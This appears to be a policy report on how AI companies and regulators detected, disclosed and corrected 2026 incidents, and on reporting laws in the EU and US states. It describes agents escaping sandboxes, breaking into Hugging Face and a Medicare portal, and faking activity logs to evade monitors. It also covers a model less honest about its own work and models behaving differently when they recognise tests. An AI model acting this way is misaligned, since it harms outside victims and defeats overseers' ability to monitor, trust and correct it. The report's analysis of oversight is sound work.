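OpenAI's prevention failed again in September, but its new monitoring worked, and detection was much better. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged the model within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. In the earlier case, 54 days passed between the first known internet access and the day OpenAI began stopping the tests.

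The 15-minute figure describes only an incident that OpenAI noticed. On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported finding several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI said it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

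OpenAI also replayed the July activity through its new monitoring. In the replay, an alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This result is encouraging but less convincing than the September one, because OpenAI had already used lessons from July to improve its monitors.

### How the second pause ended

During the second pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its own research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and misconfigured services. Some of these weaknesses let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI made repairs and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The company announced this on 23 October.

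It reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This doesn't rule out routes that are difficult to exploit or that the monitors would notice. The finding was still a better reason to restart than OpenAI had in July, when agents got past the rebuilt service the day it was ready.

By November, OpenAI had decided to train its most advanced models without any live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that this is because nobody can yet rely fully on a model's alignment, its tendency to do what people intend. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes another change, a central control that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command, even if the research project has no shutdown method of its own.

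Cutting off an agent's internet access is a simpler protection than monitoring, which requires a monitor to recognise a dangerous action and a person to respond. Even if both fail, an agent with no connection cannot attack Hugging Face. The agents that attacked OpenAI's systems during the pause showed that such separation can have gaps, so the company still has to test it.

### The Medicare portal

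After the July intrusion, OpenAI searched its records for similar cases. By 12 August it had found one from June, in which an agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government website for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system. The agent retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI told the government that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

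The access happened early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States). OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, 83 days later, on 10 September. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, and another 29 before it told Australia.

The email went to an address where the public can report security problems. Staff noticed it a day and a half later, and it took nine days for the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute to hear about the breach.

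The 29 days are harder to excuse than the 54, because OpenAI needed time to find one incident among billions of agent runs but could have sent a short warning in August. Services Australia was working on repairs by 14 September. Until it fixed the weakness, anyone else who found it might also have exploited it.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed the breach might otherwise never have become known.

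Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now had measures to notify affected parties immediately, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Nine days later, Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, made a narrower promise to Singapore. OpenAI would alert those affected as soon as it was confident that an incident had occurred, but would not commit to a deadline. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* quotes him saying that some people want a deep analysis first and others want to know at once.

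The difference between the two promises matters because a company that waits until it is confident can spend a month investigating, which is roughly what happened with Medicare. American carmakers have to report an alleged crash before they verify it, and a similar rule for AI companies would have saved Australia most of the 29 days. Lehane thought governments should set the deadlines.

As in the Medicare case, OpenAI was slow to speak about an incident in which agents had filled a German wiki. It confirmed its role in September. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that the company's leaders had known for weeks.

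The search was a success for correction because one failure led OpenAI to find others. It is reviewing tests as far back as November 2025, about 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. By October it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents that its ordinary monitoring had missed.

### Anthropic's breaches

Anthropic had similar failures. On 30 July it disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three real organisations during wrongly configured tests, the earliest in April. Harmful software from one model ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

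A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described how the company had halted external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, Reuters reported a fourth incident.

Two competing companies had the same kind of failure within a few months, so poor communication at OpenAI does not fully explain its problem. Both companies were testing how well their models could hack, and both relied on the test environment to keep the attack away from real targets. A mistake in that environment was therefore enough to cause a real intrusion.

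At the Australian hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company had found no cases involving Australian government websites. That is reassuring only if Anthropic searched as thoroughly as OpenAI, which was unaware of the Medicare breach for weeks.

### Where the time went

The table counts from the start of each failure. The last entry for the September incident relies on Associated Press reports that OpenAI had disclosed it by 25 September.

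| Failure | Company recognised it | First restriction or repair | Company told those affected or the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, from 24 April 2025 | 3 days | 3 days; full withdrawal took about 5 | Within about a week |
| OpenAI agents' unauthorised internet access, from 26 May 2026 | One team within days, but those in charge only after 54 days | 40 days, but the repair failed; tests began to stop after 54 | 56 days |
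| Intrusion into Hugging Face, from 11 July 2026 | 9 days | 8 days | 10 days |
| Medicare portal, 19 June 2026 | Up to 54 days | About 87 days | 83 days |
| Anthropic's three breaches, from April 2026 | Date unknown | Date unknown | 3 to 4 months |
| OpenAI model reaches the internet, 20 September 2026 | 15 minutes | Same day | Within 5 days |

OpenAI acted quickly once someone with enough authority understood the failure. It changed GPT-4o's instructions on the day it recognised the problem, and it began stopping the hacking tests on the day of the alert. Most of the delay came earlier, when the company failed to notice a problem or one team failed to alert another. Spending on monitoring and on clear rules for raising an alarm should therefore reduce harm more than spending on a faster way to switch off a model.

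Visibility probably explains much of the difference between GPT-4o and the Medicare portal. Millions of people could see that ChatGPT had become too flattering, and they complained, whereas nobody in Australia knew that an agent had been inside the portal. As AI companies use more agents for research that the public never sees, they will have fewer complaints to learn from.

### Thresholds set in advance

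Companies have also tried to foresee which models will be dangerous, mainly by setting capability thresholds. These are levels of dangerous ability at which a company has committed in advance to adopt stronger safeguards. The thresholds serve the same purpose as the numerical limits in *The Social Responsibility Stack*.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two capability levels, High and Critical. If a model reaches High, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the associated risks before releasing it. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also reduce them during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. A group of company leaders recommends safeguards, top management can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

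The Hugging Face intrusion exposed a weakness in this arrangement. The model mainly responsible was for internal use only, so a safeguard that OpenAI applied before release would not have covered it. It caused serious trouble during development even though OpenAI had not classified it as Critical, the highest threshold. The first model to receive that label for hacking ability came later. The framework had correctly identified hacking as a danger but placed too much of the protection at release.

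OpenAI responded by starting to rewrite the framework, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports. The failure led OpenAI to change its rules as well as its software.

The Critical threshold did affect the next model, GPT-6 Astra. By 18 August OpenAI had concluded that Astra models might have a critical level of hacking ability, and it required its strictest security for work on them. Many tasks stayed paused until staff could move them to safer systems. OpenAI formally classified Astra as Critical on 1 September and began a limited release two days later, according to *Path to Astra*.

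OpenAI acted while the evidence was still uncertain, as a proactive measure should. But nobody can tell how much the threshold contributed to the decision, which came a month after OpenAI discovered its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. The company cited both the incident and Astra's abilities as reasons for its caution. A fairer test of the threshold would be a model that crosses it when nothing has recently gone wrong and a competitor is about to release a better model.

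### The release that OpenAI cancelled

At the end of September, OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It was also more likely to go ahead with a task without asking permission, or to use outside tools even when that might be unsafe. The blogger thezvi quotes the interview in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

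OpenAI said this model was not among those affected by the second training pause. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the decision a normal part of business, since the model would not have been good for users.

This is the best evidence so far that OpenAI kept its promise from the GPT-4o case to let bad behaviour block a release. OpenAI made the correction before the public had the product, so users never experienced the fault. The decision was also easier than the one in 2025, because the company's own tests showed a problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, whereas GPT-4o's measurements looked good and only a few testers were uneasy. It isn't yet clear whether OpenAI would now stop a release because of testers' unease alone.

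Cancelling a release also leaves some risks in place. The model still exists and can cause damage without being released, as the Hugging Face agents did. OpenAI also hopes to train the model's successors from the same base. If the faults come from that base, engineers will have to remove them from each successor.

### Anthropic's weaker promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its policy's promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* report that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

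A serious argument for the change is that if the more careful company stops and the others continue, the most advanced models may come from companies that care less about safety. The careful company would also have less money and influence, and the world might be no safer.

The exception applies when people most need the promise, because companies are most tempted to neglect safeguards when they are level with their rivals. A company also decides for itself whether it has a significant lead, and it can usually find a reason to think a competitor is close. The new policy may describe more honestly what Anthropic would do, but outsiders can no longer rely on the company to pause.

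Events later in the year complicate this criticism. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training after the breaches, and OpenAI paused twice, although neither company had a comfortable lead. But the pauses were short and followed embarrassing failures. They show that a company under competitive pressure can stop for a few weeks to repair a known fault, but not that it would stop for months because of a danger that has not yet caused harm.

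### Safety cases

On 28 September, OpenAI proposed a stricter condition for training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Developers would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable models). Ideally, these documents would be as strong as safety cases.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries where accidents can kill people have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggested that developers could use them to explain why an AI system is safe enough to build or release. OpenAI's proposal applies the idea to training, where the failures of 2026 occurred.

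A safety case starts with a claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Suppose a company wants to continue a training run for another month. Its main claim might be that the agents will not harm anyone outside the company. It could support this with three smaller claims:

- The agents cannot reach the internet. The evidence is that a skilled team tried to break out for two weeks and failed.
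- If an agent does get out, a monitor will alert someone within 15 minutes. The evidence is a series of staged escapes.
- The person on duty can stop the run within a minute. The evidence is a record of unannounced drills.

The argument also shows which discoveries should stop the run. In late May 2026, one OpenAI team saw an agent on the internet when it should have had no access. Under a safety case, that observation would have contradicted the first claim, and OpenAI would have had to repair the argument before continuing. In practice it was a curiosity that nobody passed on. Connecting a small surprise to a decision that somebody has to make may be the proposal's greatest benefit.

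With a safety case, the company must also justify continuing to train, whereas with a threshold it can continue until a test gives a bad result. That difference would matter most for faults that existing tests do not measure, as with GPT-4o.

But nobody can list every way in which a new model might cause harm, for the reasons Popper gave, so even a well-organised safety case can omit the danger that matters. OpenAI acknowledges a version of this problem. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and expects that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, whereas the designers of a reactor know what its parts are for.

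A company that writes a safety case also has an interest in the conclusion. After spending heavily on a training run, it will want to find the evidence sufficient, much as Merck preferred to believe that naproxen prevented heart attacks. Someone without that interest should therefore review the safety case and have the power to reject it.

By 18 November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to employee use, and again before it could be released to the public. OpenAI says its internal advisory group "may" review these decisions under the oversight of a board committee, so the final judgment still rests with the company.

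## What do laws require companies to report and correct?

Laws in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois now require the developers of the most capable models to plan for serious risks and to report certain failures to a public authority. The laws differ most in what the authority can do next. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model, while California's emergency agency can only review a report and pass it on.

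The table compares reporting rules as of December 2026. The EU's AI Act appears twice because it sets different rules for general-purpose models, which people can adapt to many tasks, and high-risk systems, which do sensitive tasks such as screening job applications.

| | EU: general-purpose models with systemic risk | EU: high-risk systems | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
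|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits and published frameworks from 2028 |
| Who must report | Companies that provide the models | Companies that provide the systems | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| What triggers a report | Serious incident | Serious incident | Critical safety incident | Same as California | Same as California |
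| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Who receives it | The Commission's AI Office | National authorities | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
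| Power to order a correction | Yes, including withdrawal | Yes, including withdrawal | No; penalties only | Main sanction is a penalty | Main sanction is a penalty |
| Published lessons | No general duty | No general duty | Yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | Yearly report by the new office | Anonymised summary |

### Europe links the report to a remedy

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. That is a tenth of California's threshold. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the companies behind such models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure.

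Under the Act, an incident is serious if it leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. An infringement of EU laws that protect fundamental rights also counts. Suppose the imaginary pharmacy had built its chatbot on one of these models, and a child died after receiving an adult dose. The model's provider would have to report the death in Europe but probably not in California, where a single death counts only in narrow circumstances, such as a loss of control over the model.

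For these models the Act gives no deadline in days. The deadlines come from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can choose to sign. A company that signs agrees to send a first report within the following times after it learns that its model was involved:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach
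- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

The company then updates its report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. This timetable requires the company to provide both an early warning and a thorough analysis.

The final report has to describe the chain of events, the root cause and what the company has done about it. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that companies that sign the Code also accept a duty to correct the fault at every stage of a model's life, including before release. Regulators presume that a company that follows the Code complies with the Act. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show in some other way that it meets them.

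Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a company to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or recall the model. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Providers of high-risk systems must monitor them more continuously, by collecting and analysing data on how each system performs throughout its life. They must correct or withdraw a system that stops meeting the Act's requirements. If the welfare program in the Dutch city counts as AI under the Act, such a rule would have required someone to measure its errors, which nobody tracked.

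According to the law firm Freshfields, the provider of a high-risk system must investigate a serious incident without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. The provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hinder a later search for the cause. A similar rule for general-purpose models would be useful if it also protected records such as the agents' messages that OpenAI unintentionally erased.

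Companies do not yet have to follow the high-risk rules. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed them until December 2027, or until August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Companies can still prepare by using the Commission's September 2025 draft guidance on reporting serious incidents, which A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) describes.

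### What three American states want to know

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which it defines as anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. All of them must report critical safety incidents, but most of the planning duties fall only on large developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

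- Someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) without permission, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
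- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that New York and Illinois use the same four definitions. The first three apply only after someone has been harmed. Similar definitions in aviation would require pilots to report crashes but not near misses.

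On California's reporting form, a developer gives only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the model was in internal use. The developer may file an amended report if it learns more, but the law does not require one. SB 53 also does not require the developer to find the cause, correct it, or warn the people affected, so it would have set no deadline for telling the victim in a case like the Medicare breach.

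New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. In Illinois, the period begins once a developer has learned enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident occurred, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). A company therefore can't delay its report until it has finished investigating. California's period starts when the developer "discovers" the incident, which leaves more room for argument about when the period began.

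The penalties are small for companies of this size. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and Illinois' can seek up to $3 million for repeated violations. California's maximum penalty for failing to report one incident would pay for about two days of OpenAI's search through its old records. A company would probably worry more about publicity or losing customers.

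SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a serious danger to the attorney general. Large developers must also offer them an anonymous internal channel and tell them every month what the company has done about their report. The monthly updates address one of the weaknesses Dobbe identified, that staff stop reporting problems when nobody follows up. But an employee must already believe that the danger is specific and substantial, so the OpenAI team that saw an agent on the internet in May 2026 might not have used such a channel.

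### Does an incident change the next risk assessment?

Most of the duties in these laws concern future risks. A large developer in California must publish a framework that explains how it sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards and manages risks from models it uses internally. When it releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks.

Companies must also send the state confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. This duty came closest to covering the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI was using them only internally. But California sets no minimum standard for the assessments, and Arnold and Llerena warn that a company may therefore do fewer or weaker ones to have less to report. SB 53 partly counters this by requiring large developers to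 follow their frameworks, though they write those frameworks themselves.

From January 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to pay for a yearly audit by an independent firm. Lawyers disagree about how much of the audit the public will see. Skadden expects developers to publish a redacted copy of the audit report, while Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* mentions only a "high-level summary". Outside researchers could check an auditor's reasoning in a redacted report but probably not in a summary.

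Incident reports describe past events, so they complete the feedback loop only if someone then has to reconsider the plan. The EU's Code is much stronger than SB 53 on this point. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that companies that sign the Code must send the AI Office a report on each model's risks before release and update it as the risks change. The Code gives serious incidents and near misses as examples of events that can require an update. For example, if an agent escapes its sandbox but a firewall stops it from reaching the internet, the company may not have to report the escape. It would still have to revise its risk assessment if the escape undermined its earlier conclusion that the risk was acceptable.

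SB 53 requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year. The framework must also describe what would trigger an update, but the developer chooses the triggers. A developer could comply by promising a new assessment after every escape, or by promising much less. The attorney general could seek a penalty if the developer broke its promise.

Legislators also need to learn from incidents. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the Illinois agency will report on the incidents it has reviewed and recommend updates to the law. California's Department of Technology must also recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions of a frontier model and of the two classes of developer, so it does not have to consider whether the definition of a critical safety incident is too narrow.

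### An agent enters a server and harms nobody

Imagine a large developer that sells its models in Europe and the United States. On Monday 6 March 2028 it discovers that an agent taking part in a hacking test has entered an outside company's server. The agent read some files and left. It injured nobody and did no damage.

In the three states, only the definition about deception could apply. If the agent found an internet connection that an engineer had left open by mistake, it deceived nobody and no report is due. If it falsified its activity log so that the developer's monitor would not detect the connection, it probably used deception to get around monitoring.

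The developer might reply that the agent was taking part in a test, but SB 53 excludes only tests designed to provoke this kind of deception, and a test of hacking ability normally has a different purpose. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exclusion more broadly, reporting that it expressly covers the kind of test OpenAI was running.

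The remaining condition, that the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to apply. Lawyers could argue for months about whether a harmless break-in meets it. If it does, the developer must report to New York and Illinois by Thursday 9 March and to California by 21 March. Otherwise, the developer owes none of the three states a report.

The underlying problem, as Arnold and Llerena point out, is that officials need incident reports to find out whether a new danger exists, but these laws require a report only after the developer has concluded that it does. In terms of the corrective loop, a company doesn't have to report what it has detected until it has finished diagnosing it.

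In Europe, a developer that has signed the Code should probably report by 11 March, because the five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches expressly includes cyberattacks. This is uncertain for two reasons. First, the Act defines a serious incident as one that causes a listed harm, and reading files might not qualify unless they contained personal data, since data protection is a fundamental right. Second, the Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market. The Code applies throughout a model's life, but a developer could argue that the Act doesn't cover a model it has never sold. The high-risk rules would not apply, since a general-purpose agent under test is not a high-risk system.

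California officials have already faced a similar case. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the state's Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Sixteen days later, METR published its finding that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. A court could disagree with Snow. METR's finding makes deception easier to establish, although it does not settle whether the attack demonstrated an increased risk of catastrophe.

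His office told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. It is reasonable to worry that an agency receiving thousands of trivial reports may overlook an important one. But OpenAI warned a little over 100 organisations after a long search of its records, and a few officials could read that many short reports. Arnold and Llerena sensibly suggest that companies send brief notices about a wide range of events and detailed reports about only the most serious.

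### Which powers have authorities used?

California opened an online portal for incident reports, but the Cal OES page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* does not show how many it has received. SB 53 exempts the reports from the state's public records law. The first anonymised summary is due on 1 January 2027. At the August hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

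At least one company has been publicly accused of breaching its duty to follow its own framework. Fortune (2026) reports that in February a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its framework required for a model with high hacking ability. OpenAI disputed the allegation, which is not an official finding. The group could make it only because OpenAI had published its framework.

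The Commission has had its enforcement powers for about four months. It can request information from a company without announcing it, so outsiders cannot tell how often it has done so. The power may still influence companies that have never received a request, because they know they could. But that effect is hard to measure and would weaken if companies came to believe the Commission would never act.

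The best-known official inquiries of 2026 relied on older, more general powers. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, is investigating the whole industry. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) adds that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of that attack, and Senator Josh Hawley opened another. By early October, none of these inquiries had led to a published order to correct anything.

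Australia's parliament got results more quickly. Its inquiry into the Medicare breach questioned OpenAI's executives in public less than four weeks after OpenAI notified the government. A parliamentary hearing cannot order a company to repair its systems, but the public learned more about the timing of OpenAI's warning from this inquiry than it would have from a report under SB 53, which is confidential and needs only a short description of the incident.

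On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignores it breaks no law.

Four days earlier, the United States had announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China, along with a wider dialogue, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, American officials could use the channel to help persuade Chinese officials that it was an accident and not an attack. But they would need to know about the break-in, and the state laws might not require the company to tell them.

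### How quickly California is changing its law

SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack, which has prompted efforts to correct the law. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI, which opposed an earlier and stricter California bill, asked the state to strengthen SB 53. On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), he wanted companies to report "a range of loss-of-control incidents" and to be able to shut their models down in an emergency. In 2024 he had vetoed the earlier bill, which would have required such a shutdown switch.

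The recommendations appeared on 18 November. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout a model's development, and state power to order an immediate shutdown. The shutdown power would mean that California no longer depends on a company's willingness to correct a fault. The legislature has to pass these proposals before they bind anyone.

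About four months passed between the public disclosure of the attack and a proposal to close the gap in the law. That is quick for government, but OpenAI stopped and restarted its training twice in the same period. New York may be able to move faster. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the state's new office has authority to make rules, so the office might be able to clarify or widen the reporting duties without a new statute.

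Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend California's cautious start. They argue that acting too early may commit a government to ineffective rules, while waiting leaves people exposed, and that SB 53 can produce the evidence for better laws. Their argument depends heavily on the government receiving enough information about serious incidents, which they also want California to ensure. In July 2026, the evidence came from Hugging Face and from OpenAI's voluntary disclosures, not from the reporting system that the law had created.

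The federal government could still override the state laws. The White House has issued an executive order that aims to limit them through lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law as of September, according to Mission Local. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

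California's Office of Emergency Services can accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of SB 53's reporting duties if the federal rule is at least as strict. This would spare companies from reporting the same incident twice. But the federal rule does not have to require reports to California, so the state could stop receiving them unless federal officials agreed to share theirs.

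## What must institutions know and be able to do?

An authority that receives every report can still correct only the faults for which it has a remedy. For example, if four faults each need a different remedy and a regulator can order only two of those remedies, it can correct only two of the faults.

| Fault | Remedy needed | Can the regulator order it? |
|---|---|---|
| An update makes a chatbot give wrong doses | Restore the old version | Yes |
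| A company's agents keep entering outside computers | Cut their internet access | Yes |
| A hospital relies on a system with outdated training data | Retrain the system | No |
| A company hides an intrusion from the victim | Warn the victim | No |

Two of the four faults remain however hard its staff work. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, expressed this limit as the law of requisite variety, under which a controller needs at least as many distinct responses as there are disturbances calling for different responses. Aliman and Kester quote his shorter version, "only variety can destroy variety".

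The general proof assumes that any single response leads to a different result for each fault. Two faults can then lead to the same result only if the regulator responds to them differently. With R responses, at most R faults can share a result, so D faults lead to at least D/R different results. Four faults and two responses give at least two results, so the regulator cannot reach the same good result for all four faults.

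The law concerns how many different responses a regulator needs, not how many staff. A thousand inspectors who can only impose fines have one response between them, fewer than a single official with four legal powers. The number of faults that need separate responses depends on the regulator's aim. Switching the system off may deal with several faults at once if the regulator only wants to stop the harm, but each fault needs its own remedy if it wants patients to keep a working service.

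A regulator with enough responses still needs information to choose among them. Suppose it gains all four powers but knows only that something is wrong. If the faults are equally common, its first choice will be right a quarter of the time. If it can narrow each case to two faults, it will be right half the time. Ashby and Roger Conant made a related point in their 1970 theorem that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system".

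Aliman and Kester applied both results to the goal functions that people might give to machines. If a function leaves out something that affects people's moral judgements, an attacker can look for cases where it gives the wrong result. Designers cannot make human morality simpler, so they have to make the function richer. Companies and regulators can sometimes reduce the number of things that can go wrong instead. For example, OpenAI could prevent a group of faults that would otherwise need separate responses by training its most advanced models without live internet access.

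### Who has the knowledge

To choose the right response, an institution has to know what AI systems can do, where people use them, what went wrong, why it happened and whether the remedy worked. Developers have much of this knowledge.

| Knowledge | Who usually has it | What keeps it from others |
|---|---|---|
| What systems can do | Developers, and testers they admit | Trade secrets; limited access to unreleased models |
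| Where people use them | Businesses and public bodies that use them; developers, for models on their own servers | Customer confidentiality; nobody can track every downloaded copy |
| What went wrong | Developers for agents' activity; users for visible harm | Missing logs; fear of lawsuits |
| Why it went wrong | The developer's researchers | Trade secrets about training |
| Whether the remedy worked | The developer | Outsiders often have only the developer's account |

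The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, argues that outside assessors can complement a company's internal safety work but cannot replace it, because internal teams know their systems so well. This is true, but it also gives outsiders reason to worry, because the people who know most about a fault work for the company that might have to pay for it.

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face intrusion was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. No court has yet tested these allegations. Such a lawsuit gives every developer a reason to be careful about what it writes down, because an honest internal report could become evidence against it. Aviation dealt with a similar fear by promising pilots limited immunity.

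Trade secrets mainly hide the causes of a model's behaviour. Those causes may lie in its training data, but Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* found that OpenAI had described some of its methods for acquiring data without making clear exactly which ones it used.

Outsiders may find it hardest to learn whether a remedy worked. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release, its experts took six hours to find a general way past the safeguards against misuse for hacking. OpenAI said it had addressed the weakness and that its own tests of the final version confirmed this. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not properly test the final version. The public therefore had to rely on OpenAI's word that the remedy worked.

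### When the evidence itself misleads

Even an institution with full access can be misled if a model behaves differently during a test. In *Evaluation Faking*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 17 language models a standard set of harmful requests and counted how often each model responded safely. They repeated the test with different amounts of information about whether the model was being tested, and used another model to look for signs in the written reasoning that the model had recognized the test.

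Without information about the test, DeepSeek-V3 responded safely 55 per cent of the time and recognised the test in 3 per cent of cases. When the researchers described the test to it in detail, it recognised the test in 94 per cent of cases and almost always responded safely. The comparison is artificial because a real tester would not announce the test. In a more realistic version, the researchers gave models a memory of their recent answers, and some models worked out from those records that they were being tested.

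Recognising a test didn't always change a model's behaviour. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, recognised the test in 92 per cent of cases when it had a memory of earlier tests, but still responded safely only 7 per cent of the time. Being observed improves some models' behaviour more than others', so a regulator can't correct every test score by the same amount, and nobody can calculate the right correction from the test alone.

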